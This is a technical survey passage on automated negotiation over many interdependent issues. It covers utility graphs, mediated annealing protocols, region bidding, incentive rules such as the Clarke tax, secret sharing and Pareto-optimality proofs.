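The coefficient $\alpha_{cd}$ is the extra utility from a yes on both $c$ and $d$. It is positive for complements, such as the machine and the timber, and negative for substitutes. An additive utility has $k = 1$. The utility for scheduling conflicting jobs is 2-additive, because each pair's score expands to $x_i + x_j - 2x_i x_j$. With $k = m$, the formula covers every possible utility over $m$ yes/no issues, apart from a constant, but it may need $2^m$ coefficients. With $k = 2$, a hundred issues need at most 4,950 coefficients for pairs.

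Robu, Somefun and La Poutré (2005), in *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs*, give an example with a buyer, here agent a, and a seller, agent b, who negotiate over four goods and a price. In dollars, the goods are worth

$$7x_1 + 5x_2 - 5x_1x_2 + 4x_2x_3 + 4x_2x_4$$

to the buyer, and each good costs the seller 2. Goods 1 and 2 are substitutes, and goods 3 and 4 are worthless to the buyer without good 2.

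The price simplifies the tradeoff problem. Agent a can choose the bundle with the highest gains from trade (a's value minus b's cost), then set the price so that b's profit equals its fallback. The highest gain is 7, either from goods 2, 3 and 4 (13 − 6) or from all four (15 − 8). If b's fallback is 3, a offers 9 for the three goods or 11 for all four, and keeps a gain of 4 either way.

Issues with many possible values call for a different form. Fujita, Ito and Klein, in *An Approach to Scalable Multi-issue Negotiation*, build on the earlier protocol of Ito and colleagues and describe a utility by weighted constraints. Each constraint sets a range for one or more issues and pays out a fixed amount if the package falls within all of those ranges. The agent's utility is the total from all the constraints that the package satisfies. In their example, with values from 0 to 9, an agent has four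 constraints:

| Constraint | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–4 | any | 4–6 | any | 20 |
| B | any | 5 | 3–7 | 1–6 | 40 |
| C | 3–8 | any | any | any | 25 |
| D | 4 | 2–7 | 9 | 4–5 | 50 |

The agent's maximum utility is 85, which it gets by satisfying A, B and C, for example when issues 1 to 4 have the values 4, 5, 6 and 4. If issue 3 is 9 instead, C and D together give a utility of 75. Lowering issue 3 to 8, 7 and then 6 changes the utility to 25, 65 and then 85, so an agent that moves one step at a time and accepts only improvements stays at 75.

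### Cutting the utility graph

Robu and colleagues represent a k-additive utility as a utility graph, with a node for each issue and a link between any two issues that share a term. In the example with four goods, good 2 has a link to each of the others, and there are no other links. Once the buyer has decided about good 2, it can therefore decide about each of the others separately:

- Without good 2, good 1 adds 7 − 2 = 5 and the other two are not worth their cost. The total gain is 5.
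- With good 2, the gain starts at 5 − 2 = 3. Good 1 adds 7 − 5 − 2 = 0, and goods 3 and 4 add 4 − 2 = 2 each. The total gain is 7.

Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, apply the same idea to much larger graphs. Their algorithm maximises the sum of the two agents' utilities:

1. Merge the two agents' graphs, so that two issues have a link if they share a term in either agent's utility.
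2. Choose a set of connecting issues whose removal splits the graph into separate parts.
3. For every combination of settings of the connecting issues, find the best settings within each part by trying them all.
4. Add up the results of the parts for each combination and keep the combination with the highest total.

The result is exact because, once the connecting issues are fixed, no term involves issues from two different parts. The best package therefore combines the best settings for each part. A poor choice of connecting issues slows the search but doesn't change the utility it finds.

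If there are $s$ connecting issues and the parts contain $p_1, \dots, p_k$ other issues, the number of evaluations is

$$2^s \left(2^{p_1} + 2^{p_2} + \dots + 2^{p_k}\right).$$

Suppose every issue has two possible values, and one issue connects a group of four issues to a group of three. Searching each group separately for each value of the connecting issue means checking 2 × (16 + 8) = 48 combinations, compared with 2⁸ = 256 for trying every package. With ten issues in each group, it means checking 4,096 combinations instead of about 2.1 million.

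The formula also shows why the parts are hard to choose. A few large parts are slow to search, but many small ones require more connecting issues, each of which doubles the work. Robu and Klein use hMETIS to choose the connecting issues. It is a free graph-partitioning program that engineers use for tasks such as circuit design, and the user must set the number of parts.

Without a price, b's fallback makes the parts depend on each other even after the cut, because a gain for b in one part can make up for a loss in another. Agent a therefore needs more than one best setting per part, and can keep every setting that is Pareto optimal within its part. It can discard the rest, because replacing one of them with a better setting would improve the whole package for at least one agent without harming the other. Robu and Klein do this in a variant for agents that only say which of two packages they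 prefer. On graphs of up to 100 issues, the variant needed about 4 to 5.5 times as many queries. When there are many parts, combining their lists can itself be hard, much like a knapsack problem.

### How large and how dense the graph can be

Robu and Klein tested the algorithm on artificial 2-additive utilities with as many links as issues, so that each issue has two links on average. They compared three types of graph. For 50 issues, trying every package would take about 10¹⁵ evaluations.

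| Type of graph | How the links arise | Connecting issues | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | New links favour issues that already have many | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world | Neighbours have links, a few of which are moved at random | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Random | Any two issues are equally likely to have a link | 8–10 | 806,912 |

In a scale-free graph, removing a few issues with many links splits the rest into small fragments. A random graph with the same number of links has no such hubs, and the search takes 13 times as many evaluations. A computer can easily perform the number of evaluations required in all three cases, but no human negotiator could answer 60,000 questions about hypothetical packages.

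For 1,000 issues, Robu and Klein generated 100 graphs of each type, cut them into 5 to 150 parts and used the formula to estimate how much computation the search would take. The estimate was lowest at about 40 parts of about 25 issues each. They completed negotiations only with 20 to 200 issues and scale-free graphs. Their results for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 issues are estimates from the formula.

They also cut scale-free graphs of up to 10,000 issues into parts of about 20 and found that only 2.5% of the issues were connecting issues. They conclude that negotiations of this size are potentially tractable. Their own formula doesn't support this, since 2.5% of 10,000 is 250 connecting issues, which have 2²⁵⁰ (about 10⁷⁵) combinations of settings.

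A recursive method, which Robu and Klein mention in passing, could be much faster than fixing all the connecting issues at once, because most parts touch only a few of them. Suppose there are 1,000 two-setting issues in a chain and each shares a term only with the next. An agent can go along the chain and record the best total so far for each setting of the current issue. Each link requires four sums, so the whole chain takes about 4,000. Cutting the same chain into 40 parts and trying every combination of the 39 connecting issues would take more than 10²⁰ evaluations. The recursive method is limited by how many issues the agent has to keep open at the same time, but this number can stay small in a very large graph.

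Neither version is practical for dense graphs. If nearly every issue is linked to every other, no small set of connecting issues separates them, and the agent must try almost every package. Robu and Klein consider such utilities highly unlikely in real life. They expect scale-free graphs to be common in electronic commerce, but the research they cite for this is about networks such as the web, not negotiators' preferences. Combining two agents' sparse graphs can also produce a denser one if their utilities link different pairs of issues. The experiments cover only yes/no issues. Issues with $d$ options work the same way, with powers of $d$ in place of powers of 2, but continuous issues would require a more complex extension.

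The graph can also help a seller that doesn't know the buyer's utility. In Robu and colleagues' experiments, the seller knows only which dependencies might exist. It raises its estimate of a combination's value when the buyer asks for that combination, lowers its estimates for the alternatives, and recalculates the best bundle after each counter-offer. With 50 goods, the agreements achieved around 97% of the maximum gains from trade, even when the dependence was strong. In these tests, the seller could cut the graph at sets of only one or two goods.

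### Grouping issues and ignoring the links between groups

When a graph is too dense to cut exactly, an agent can ignore some of the links. For 2-additive utilities, an agent that drops some of the product terms and optimises the rest exactly loses at most the sum of the absolute values of the dropped coefficients. Dropping the links with coefficients closest to zero therefore keeps the possible loss small.

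Fujita and colleagues use this approach for negotiations with a mediator and several agents. Each agent tells the mediator how strongly the issues in each pair depend on each other, but not how much it values the packages. The mediator adds up these figures and looks for the grouping with the least dependence between groups. The agents then bid on whole packages and split each bid by group, and the mediator looks for compatible bids within each group.

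Fujita and colleagues compare four measures of dependence between two issues. Three of them are sums over the constraints that involve both issues, shown here for two pairs from the table of constraints above:

| Measure | Issues 1 and 2 | Issues 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of constraints | 1 | 2 |
| Number of issues in those constraints | 4 | 7 |
| Utility of those constraints | 50 | 90 |

The fourth measure is the product of the last two, after scaling. It led to better agreements than counting constraints did, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the test cases.

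Grouping made agreement more likely but lowered its quality. Without groups, the same bidding method found the best packages in the two smallest test cases, but in the third it failed in every negotiation. The mediator could examine only about 6.4 million combinations of bids, which limited four agents to about 50 bids each, and with many issues these bids rarely overlapped. With more groups, negotiations failed less often, but the agreements were worse because more dependencies crossed group boundaries. Fujita and colleagues measured quality against the best package that a heuristic search had found, so the agreements may be further from the true optimum than they report.

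*Scalable Negotiation Protocol based on Issue-Grouping for Highly Nonlinear Situation*, by Fujita, Ito and Klein, describes a second protocol, in which each agent proposes its own grouping of the issues and the mediator merges groups that overlap. If one agent proposes {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} and another proposes {1, 2, 6} and {3, 4, 7}, the merged groups are {1, 2, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 7}. The merged groups were larger with 20 agents than with 3, and the mediator ignored less of the dependence between issues. This protocol found better packages than a search without groups, but some of the improvement may come from extra search steps, because it had 500 steps for each group and the search without groups had 500 in total.

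### Averaging the dependence away

Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov proposed in 2006 that an agent replace its utility with an additive one. Tykhonov (2010), in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies*, explains the method using a job candidate, here agent a, who negotiates with an employer, agent b. The issues are the number of working days per week, $x_1$, from 0 to 5, and the number of days of childcare that the employer provides, $x_2$, from 0 to 3. The candidate's utility is the average of two evaluations, one for each issue, but each depends on both issues:

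$$v_1 = 0.01x_1^2 + 0.03x_1x_2 + 0.028x_2^2, \qquad v_2 = 1 - 0.04x_1^2 + 0.13x_1x_2 - 0.11x_2^2.$$

This gives a total of

$$U_a = 0.5 - 0.015x_1^2 + 0.08x_1x_2 - 0.041x_2^2.$$

The product $x_1x_2$ makes the value of each issue depend on the other. Two days of childcare raise the candidate's utility from 0.13 to 0.76 when there are five working days, but the same childcare lowers it from 0.50 to 0.34 when there are none.

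The agent removes the dependence in four steps:

1. It estimates how much utility it will get from the likely outcome. The candidate assumes that the employer wants more work and less childcare, and arrives at $m = 0.74$. An agent that knows nothing about the other side can take the midpoint between the lowest utility it would accept and the highest it could get.
2. It gives each package a weight that depends on how close its utility is to $m$:

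$$\psi(x) = e^{-(U_a(x) - m)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

   With σ = 0.19, a package worth 0.74 has a weight of 1, one worth 0.55 has a weight of 0.37, and one worth 0.36 has a weight of 0.02. An agent that is less sure of its estimate uses a flatter curve.
3. It averages each issue's evaluation over all values of the other issues, using these weights. For working days the result is

$$\bar v_1(x_1) = \frac{\int \psi(x_1, x_2)\, v_1(x_1, x_2)\, dx_2}{\int \psi(x_1, x_2)\, dx_2},$$

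   which depends on $x_1$ alone.
4. It compares the new utility with the original one to see where the errors are large.

In any additive utility, the values of (5, 0) and (0, 3) have the same sum as the values of (5, 3) and (0, 0), where each pair lists working days and then days of childcare. The candidate's true utilities add up to 0.26 for the first two packages and 1.46 for the other two. Because these sums differ by 1.2, any additive utility must be wrong by at least 0.3 on at least one of the four packages.

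Tykhonov reports errors of almost 0.5 but considers them harmless, because they affect packages with more childcare than work, which nobody would propose. Some other errors are more dangerous. The formula above gives the employer's favourite package, five working days without childcare, a utility of about 0.8 for the candidate, although its true utility is about 0.13.

Tykhonov therefore has the agent search with the additive utility, then check each package it finds before offering it. The agent calculates the package's original utility, which is easy even though searching for a good package under that utility is hard. If the original and additive utilities differ by more than a threshold δ (here not the discount factor), the agent looks for another package. It also judges incoming offers by their original utility.

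In the example, averaging didn't change the outcome. Tykhonov first had the candidate search all packages using its original utility, then repeated the negotiation with the averaged one. Both negotiations lasted four rounds and ended with 4.5 working days and 2 days of childcare, though the offers along the way differed. This deal is not Pareto optimal, because five working days with the same childcare would raise the candidate's utility from 0.75 to 0.76 and the employer's from 0.62 to 0.67. Averaging can't have caused the loss, since the negotiation with the original utility ended in the same deal. The loss comes from the bargaining strategy, in which an agent aims for a certain utility for itself and doesn't look for the package that is best for the other side.

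Larger tests used random quadratic utilities and again compared each outcome with that of an exhaustive search using the original utility. With four issues and no check, the average difference was only −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard deviation was 0.09, and the agent had a 19.6% chance of a result more than 10% worse. With the check and a threshold of 0.01, the average difference was almost zero and the standard deviation fell to 0.045. Tykhonov recommends a threshold of 0.02, because a smaller one takes more computation for little benefit and a larger one worsens the outcomes. The method was still fast enough with ten issues, but the quality of its agreements there is unknown because exhaustive search was possible only for up to six issues.

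Averaging works only if utility changes gradually from one package to the next. The later paper *Eliminating issue dependencies in complex negotiation domains* assumes that typical utilities are "near linear". Weighted constraints with narrow ranges violate this assumption, because a single step can remove most of an agent's utility.

Averaging gives the agent nothing to guide its search in the ring of five conflicting jobs. Swapping Monday and Tuesday for all the jobs changes no schedule's score, so each job is worth the same on either day once the agent averages over the others. Every schedule therefore has the same averaged utility. Cutting the graph solves this problem easily, because fixing the days of two non-neighbouring jobs splits the other three into a single job and a pair. With 100 issues and a small product term for each of the 4,950 pairs, no cut separates the issues, but an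 additive approximation may be accurate enough if the product terms are small in total compared with the issues' own weights.

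## Searching for a good package when utilities are private

The tradeoff problem involves both agents' utilities, because a maximises its own and b's determines which packages b will accept. In most negotiations each agent knows only its own utility, so neither can write the problem down. When issues are independent, an agent can learn something about the other side from that side's concessions. In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) consider this impractical when there are many interdependent issues.

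Agent a could ask b for its weights, but b can gain by lying. In the two-round example with linear utilities, b values the machine week at 2 and the timber at 1. Its fallback is 1.5, so a offers it three quarters of the machine week. Suppose b instead claims to value each at 1.5. Its apparent fallback is still 1.5, but a must now offer the whole machine week to match it. Agent b's true utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and a's falls from 2.25 to 2.

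A mediator can get around this distrust by asking each agent limited questions in private. It usually looks for a package with high social welfare (the sum of the agents' utilities) rather than the proposer's best package, and either agent can still refuse the result if its fallback is worth more. A package that maximizes social welfare is also Pareto optimal, because any package that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher sum.

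### Revising a single text

In single-text mediation, which Howard Raiffa described for human negotiators in 1982, the parties criticise one draft instead of exchanging rival proposals. A simple computer version works as follows:

1. The mediator draws up a complete package at random.
2. It changes one randomly chosen issue and shows the new package to both agents.
3. Each agent privately votes to accept or reject the change.
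4. If both accept, the new package becomes the current text. Otherwise the mediator goes back to the old one.
5. The mediator repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of proposals.

The simplest kind of agent is a hill climber, which accepts a change only if the change raises its own utility. Klein and colleagues found that, with two hill climbers, this mediator reached 98% of the best possible social welfare when issues were independent, but only 87% when pairs of issues interacted.

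Local optima in the agents' utilities are one reason for the shortfall. Another is that hill climbers veto the first half of any trade. Suppose the two workshops have linear utilities, and the machine week and the timber must each go entirely to one of them. The first draft gives workshop a the machine and workshop b the timber, and is worth 1 to each workshop. Swapping the two items would give each workshop 2, but the mediator changes only one issue at a time. Workshop a refuses to give up the machine because it would lose 1, and b refuses to give up the timber for the same reason, so the draft never changes.

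The 98% is therefore surprisingly high. If each agent's weight for each issue is a random number between −1 and 1, hill climbers settle the issues where their interests coincide and leave the others as they were in the first draft. This gives them only about 75% of the optimum. Klein and colleagues don't describe the utilities behind the 98%, and the figure probably doesn't apply to negotiations with a lot of conflict.

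The mediator could solve the workshops' problem by changing two issues at once. But 100 issues contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and some improvements require changing many more than three issues at once.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so that it can cross a valley to reach a higher peak. An agent that uses it accepts every improvement, and accepts a loss with a probability that depends on a "temperature" $T$:

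$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\text{loss}/T}\right),$$

where the loss is the utility of the current text minus that of the new package. (The printed formula has max in place of min, which would make the agent accept everything.) The agent accepts a loss of 1 with probability 0.90 at $T = 10$, 0.37 at $T = 1$ and 0.02 at $T = 0.25$. It starts hot and cools down gradually, so by the end it behaves like a hill climber. Annealing is certain to find the global optimum eventually only if the cooling is impractically slow. At any usable speed it comes without a guarantee.

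If both workshops anneal at $T = 1$, each accepts its half of the swap with probability 0.37. If the mediator proposes the two changes in succession, the workshops accept both with probability 0.14. At $T = 0.25$ that probability is about 0.0003, so the agents have to make such trades while the temperature is still high.

Klein and colleagues tested annealing on contracts with 100 yes/no clauses, which allow about $10^{30}$ packages. With $S_i = 1$ if clause $i$ is in the contract and 0 if it isn't, an agent's utility was

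$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} H_{ij}\,S_i S_j,$$

where each $H_{ij}$ was a random number between −1 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. Every clause interacts with every other, so the mediator can't cut this utility graph into manageable parts.

| Strategies | Social welfare | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both climb hills | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Agent 1 climbs, agent 2 anneals | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
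| Both anneal | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A score of 1 in the last two columns means the agent got its own favourite package. Since nobody can examine $10^{30}$ packages, Klein and colleagues also used annealing to estimate the efficient frontier, with a program that had access to both agents' utilities. If that program missed the true optimum, the scores are too high.

In a typical run with two hill climbers, the mediator found only two changes that both would accept. Two annealers considered many more packages and ended close to the estimated frontier. But an annealer does badly against a hill climber. While the annealer's temperature is high, it accepts almost any change, whereas the hill climber accepts only changes that raise its own utility, so the package moves towards a peak in the hill climber's utility.

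Hill climbing is therefore the better strategy against either kind of opponent. It earns 0.73 instead of 0.51 against a hill climber and 0.99 instead of 0.84 against an annealer. But if both agents hill climb, each earns about 0.73, when each could have earned 0.84 if both had annealed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy leads to a worse result for both.

Klein and colleagues tried two ways for the agents themselves to escape it. In the first, an agent plays tit-for-tat by starting as an annealer and switching to hill climbing if the other agent turns out to be a hill climber. Annealers accept far more proposals than hill climbers, but the difference is clear only after several hundred proposals. This is late, because the first 100 proposals determine 40 to 60% of the final social welfare. The following table shows an agent's payoffs in unscaled utility.

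| Own strategy | Against a hill climber | Against an annealer | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Annealing | 180 | 550 | 550 |
| Tit-for-tat | 340 | 550 | 550 |

Klein and colleagues call this inconclusive, since no strategy is best against every opponent. But the figures do include a good equilibrium, in which both agents play tit-for-tat and neither can gain by switching. Two hill climbers are also in equilibrium, so each agent still needs some reason to expect the other to play tit-for-tat.

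Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2010), in *Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations*, use the price of anarchy to measure how much selfish strategies can reduce social welfare. It is the best possible social welfare divided by the social welfare of the worst equilibrium. For the table above, it is 1,100/800, or about 1.4. Two hill climbers get 27% less than two annealers on the unscaled figures, but only 12% less on the scaled ones.

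The second remedy was to start annealing at a lower temperature. With half the clauses in the contract, changing one clause typically moves an agent's utility by about 6 points. An agent that starts at $T = 3$ accepts a loss of that size about one time in seven. In the experiments, starting at this temperature protected the annealer from a hill climber, but social welfare was only slightly better than with two hill climbers.

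### A mediator that takes the risks

Klein and colleagues avoided the dilemma by moving the annealing from the agents to the mediator. The agents can remain hill climbers. The mediator sometimes continues from a package that one or both agents rejected, but does so less often as the negotiation goes on.

With plain accept and reject votes, this led to much lower social welfare than two annealing agents had achieved. The mediator couldn't distinguish a change that helps one agent a lot and hurts the other slightly from one that does the reverse. Klein and colleagues therefore had each agent mark its votes as strong or weak, with about half of its acceptances and half of its rejections in each class. The mediator adds up the two votes:

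| Vote | Points |
|---|---|
| Strong accept | 1 |
| Weak accept | 0 |
| Weak reject | −1 |
| Strong reject | −2 |

The mediator adopts any change with a total of at least 0. This includes every change that both agents accept, and every change that one agent strongly accepts and the other weakly rejects. If the total is negative, the mediator adopts the change only with the small probability that annealing allows.

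This is enough for the workshops to make their swap. Suppose a gain or loss of 2 counts as strong and a gain or loss of 1 as weak. When the mediator proposes moving the timber to a, a strongly accepts, b weakly rejects, and the total is 0, so the change goes through. When it proposes moving the machine to b, b strongly accepts, a weakly rejects, and that change goes through too. Neither agent would have agreed to both steps, but both are better off at the end. In the experiments with 100 clauses, this mediator reached about 99% of the estimated optimum, although each agent gave it only two bits of information per proposal.

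The rule depends on agents reporting honestly how much they care, but they have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose workshop a calls all its votes strong. It gets the timber as before. But when the mediator then proposes moving the machine to b, a reports its weak rejection as strong, and the total falls to −1. Unless the mediator happens to accept the proposal despite the negative total, a keeps both the machine and the timber.

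A cap on strong votes doesn't solve the problem. A low cap deprives the mediator of information it needs, and a high cap lets an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end. Klein and colleagues had more success with a rule about overridden objections. Each time the mediator adopts a change that one agent wants and the other rejects, it counts a win for the first agent. Neither agent may ever be more than three wins ahead.

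| Votes | Welfare without the rule | Payoffs without the rule | Welfare with the rule | Payoffs with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.99 | 0.84 each | 0.98 | 0.84 each |
| One exaggerates | 0.93 | Exaggerator 0.93, honest agent 0.66 | 0.92 | Exaggerator 0.78, honest agent 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.92 | 0.81 each | 0.91 | 0.79 each |

Without the rule, each agent does better by exaggerating, whatever the other agent does, so the agents face another prisoner's dilemma. The rule makes honesty the better choice whether the other agent exaggerates or not. Because the two agents must win at about the same rate, an exaggerator uses many of its wins on small gains, while an honest agent uses nearly all of its wins on changes that matter a lot to it.

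The margin against an exaggerator is narrow, at 0.81 to 0.79, and comes from simulations. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues call a protocol incentive compatible if telling the truth is an agent's best strategy when the others are truthful, and strategy-proof if it is best whatever the others do. The parity rule was strategy-proof against the lies that Klein and colleagues tried, which were exaggerating all the time, at random, or only near the end. They did not prove that no other lie would benefit an agent, such as rejecting changes it likes in order to save its tokens.

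The protocol also has limits as a search method. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues point out that the votes help the mediator decide which package to continue from, but not which issue to change next. Klein and colleagues note that effects between pairs of issues are relatively easy to optimise, and that effects among three or more produce harder problems. Annealing is also slow; in their tests, annealing agents needed about 800 proposals to settle, while hill climbers needed about 100. Each further vote also reveals a little more about an agent's preferences.

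To speed up the search, they suggested that agents tell the mediator which issues depend heavily on each other. Robu and Klein took this idea much further in 2025 with the graph-cutting search, in which the mediator asks the agents for the values of partial packages. If the agents answer honestly, this search finds the exact optimum, which annealing cannot guarantee. But it is impractical for dense graphs like those of the 2003 experiment. It also has no counterpart to the parity rule. The mediator maximises the sum of the reported values, so an agent that exaggerates its values pulls the result towards its favourite package.

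### Bidding on regions

Voting on one package at a time is a slow way to explore a large space. In the protocol by Ito and colleagues, each agent first searches its own utility privately and then tells the mediator about whole regions it likes. The protocol suits utilities made up of weighted constraints, where every package in a region can satisfy the same constraints. It has four steps:

1. Each agent picks random packages and calculates what they are worth to it.
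2. It improves each one by simulated annealing. Nobody can exploit the agent's willingness to accept losses here, because no other agent is involved.
3. If an improved package is worth more than a threshold, the agent works out which constraints it satisfies. The region where all of these hold becomes a bid, with a value attached.
4. The mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each agent, whose regions overlap. It chooses the combination with the highest total value and takes a package from the overlap.

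An agent with the four constraints A, B, C and D from the earlier example, with four issues and 10,000 possible packages, could submit these bids:

| Constraints satisfied | Number of packages in the region | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 36 | 85 |
| C and D | 12 | 75 |
| B and C | 180 | 65 |
| A and C | 600 | 45 |
| C | 6,000 | 25 |

If the mediator checks every combination, it finds the best package that the submitted bids allow. That package can still be far from the true optimum, because an agent's sampling may have missed the region that contains it. The guarantee also depends on agents reporting their values honestly, and the basic selection rule does not stop an agent from overstating the value of its favourite region.

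The number of bid combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The mediator's limit of 6.4 million combinations allows about 2,500 bids per agent with two agents, 186 with three and 23 with five. *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2008) found that with five agents and seven issues, about 40% of negotiations failed because no bids overlapped. Even with three to five issues, failures rose steeply once there were more than three agents, and the protocol found no agreements with more than five.

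A rough calculation shows why the search fails so suddenly as agents are added. Suppose two bids are compatible on any one issue with probability 0.8, independently of the other issues. Two agents' bids are then compatible on all seven issues about one time in five. With five agents there are ten pairs of bids, so a combination is compatible with probability $0.8^{70}$, or about once in six million. The mediator can therefore expect to find about one agreement among all the combinations it is allowed to check. With ten agents there are 45 pairs, and the probability falls to $0.8^{315}$, so the mediator has almost no chance of finding an agreement.

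Two agents don't run into this limit for a long time, but they can still fail if their utilities are rugged, with many narrow peaks. Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues showed that such protocols perform drastically worse in that case. An agent that samples well finds its highest and narrowest peaks, which are the regions least likely to overlap with anyone else's. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues had agents and the mediator weigh a bid's utility against its chance of leading to a deal.

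A simple score of this kind multiplies the value of a bid by the size of its region raised to a power β. With β = 0, the agent in the table prefers the region worth 85. With β = 0.2, the scores of the five bids are 174, 123, 184, 162 and 142, so it prefers the region worth 65, which is five times as large. With β = 1, it would offer the 6,000 packages worth 25. A larger β represents an agent that is more averse to ending without a deal.

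Each agent would like the others to bid cautiously. If agent b offers broad regions, agent a can bid only on its own peaks and still find an overlap. When both reason this way, their bids don't overlap and the negotiation fails. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues analysed agents with different attitudes to risk and found that the price of anarchy was high and sometimes infinite, for example when the worst equilibrium produces no deal and so no social welfare. Earlier experiments did not reveal this problem because all their agents had the same neutral attitude to risk. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues then changed how the mediator identifies deals from the submitted bids, so that the outcome depends less on the agents' choice of strategy.

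### Paying for honesty

When utilities can be measured in money, a payment rule can make honesty the best strategy without relying on simulations. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues describe one such rule, the Clarke tax, which charges each agent for the effect its participation has on the others.

Suppose the workshops must again allocate the machine and the timber whole, and each reports its values to the mediator. If both report honestly, the mediator gives b the machine and a the timber, for a total of 4. Without a, b would have got everything, worth 3 to it. Since b now gets only 2, a pays the difference of 1 and has a net utility of 1. If a instead claims that both goods are worth 10 to it, it gets everything but has to pay 3, so its net utility is 0.

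The rule works because agent a's net utility equals the true social welfare of the chosen package minus an amount that a can't influence. Agent a therefore wants the mediator to maximise true social welfare, and an honest report makes it do so. But this holds only if the mediator finds the exact maximum. With a heuristic such as annealing, an agent may gain from a false report that happens to steer the search to a better package. The rule is therefore least reliable when the agents' utilities make the best package hard to find.

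It is also expensive. Agent b pays 1 as well, and returning the money in a way that depends on the agents' reports would weaken the incentive. Each workshop ends with a net utility of 1, the same as if a had kept the machine, b had kept the timber, and nobody had paid.

### Hiding utilities from the mediator

Even honest agents may not want to tell a mediator much, since the information could hurt them in later negotiations. Fujita, Ito and Klein measure disclosure by the number of packages that an agent's bids cover. In their threshold adjustment protocol, agents start by bidding only on regions worth at least 900 to them. If no bids overlap, each lowers its threshold and tries again, but no agent has to go below 200. The reduction in each round is

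$$100 \times \frac{R - R_i}{R},$$

where $R_i$ is the number of packages that agent $i$ has revealed and $R$ is the total for all agents. If a has revealed 300 packages and b 100, a lowers its threshold by 25 and b by 75. The agent that has disclosed less must concede more.

For larger groups, Fujita and colleagues use the two agents willing to reveal the most as representatives. These two look for overlapping bids and propose the result to the others, who only say whether it is worth at least 200 to them. The mediator therefore reconciles only two sets of bids, however large the group is. In tests with five issues, this protocol never failed, and agents revealed less than under the basic protocol. With four issues and up to 100 agents, it reached more than 80% of the best social welfare that an annealing program could find, but only after the researchers had given the agents a common region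 that all of them would accept.

Representatives can choose the agreement that suits them best, while the others can only refuse it. This gives agents a reason to volunteer information, but also to overstate how much they are willing to reveal, because the mediator picks the representatives using figures the agents report themselves.

*Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space* (Fujita, 2011) divides the mediator's work among several mediators, none of whom learns any agent's utility. A standard cryptographic technique for this is secret sharing. To hide a utility of 2, agent a chooses a random straight line that has the value 2 at zero, such as $2 + 5z$, and gives each of three mediators one other point on it. Agent b does the same with $2 - 3z$.

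| | Hidden value | Mediator 1 | Mediator 2 | Mediator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent a | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Agent b | 2 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Each mediator adds up the two numbers it has received. The sums lie on the line $4 + 2z$, so the mediators can recover the social welfare of 4 from them without seeing either agent's utility. One point doesn't determine a line, so a single mediator learns nothing. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, because ordinary numbers would leak some information through their size.)

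With only two agents, publishing the sum of their utilities would let each agent subtract its own and learn the other's. So the mediators have to compare packages without publishing the totals, which takes more computation and communication. Fujita's hybrid protocol reduces the communication by combining the divided mediator with a take-it-or-leave-it procedure that needs less communication.

Researchers are still working on how well secure computation scales. Sakuma, Kawachi and Okuhara evaluate this for multi-issue negotiation in a paper in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (Hayama, 2025). If two of the three mediators in the table pool their data, they can work out both agents' utilities, because two points determine a line. Secure computation also doesn't stop agents from lying, since the mediators add up whatever numbers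 the agents enter.

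## How approximation can cost a package deal its Pareto optimality, and how to check

Fatima and colleagues give just one reason why a package deal may stop being Pareto optimal when utilities are nonlinear: agents can only approximate the best tradeoff. If the proposer computes its best package exactly, the deal is Pareto optimal whatever the shape of the utilities, as long as the proposer gives the other agent at least its fallback utility and breaks ties in that agent's favour.

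### An exact solution is Pareto optimal for any utilities

Let $x^*$ be the package that maximises $U_a$ among those with $U_b \ge F_b$. If several packages tie for the highest $U_a$, let $x^*$ be the one $b$ likes best. Now suppose another package $y$ makes one agent better off and neither worse off.

1. Since $U_b(y) \ge U_b(x^*) \ge F_b$, agent b would accept $y$, so a could have proposed it.
2. Agent a proposed its best acceptable package, so $U_a(y)$ can't be higher than $U_a(x^*)$. It isn't lower either, so the two are equal.
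3. The improvement must therefore go to b. But then $y$ ties with $x^*$ for a and is better for b, and a would have picked $y$ when it broke the tie.

The proof assumes nothing about slopes, shares or independence, so it covers increasing returns, interdependent issues and indivisible issues. It only requires that a best package exists, which is certain if there are finitely many packages or if the issues are divisible and the utilities are continuous. The proof that Fatima and colleagues give for the linear case doesn't use linearity either.

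Ties matter when an agent can have enough of something. Suppose workshop a has work for only half the machine week, and b already gets its fallback in timber. Agent a is then indifferent between keeping half the week and keeping all of it, but if it keeps all of it, the machine stands idle for half the week. To break the tie, agent a can solve a second problem that maximises $U_b$ while holding its own utility at the optimum. It can skip this step if the issues are divisible, the utilities are continuous and agent a always wants more of everything.

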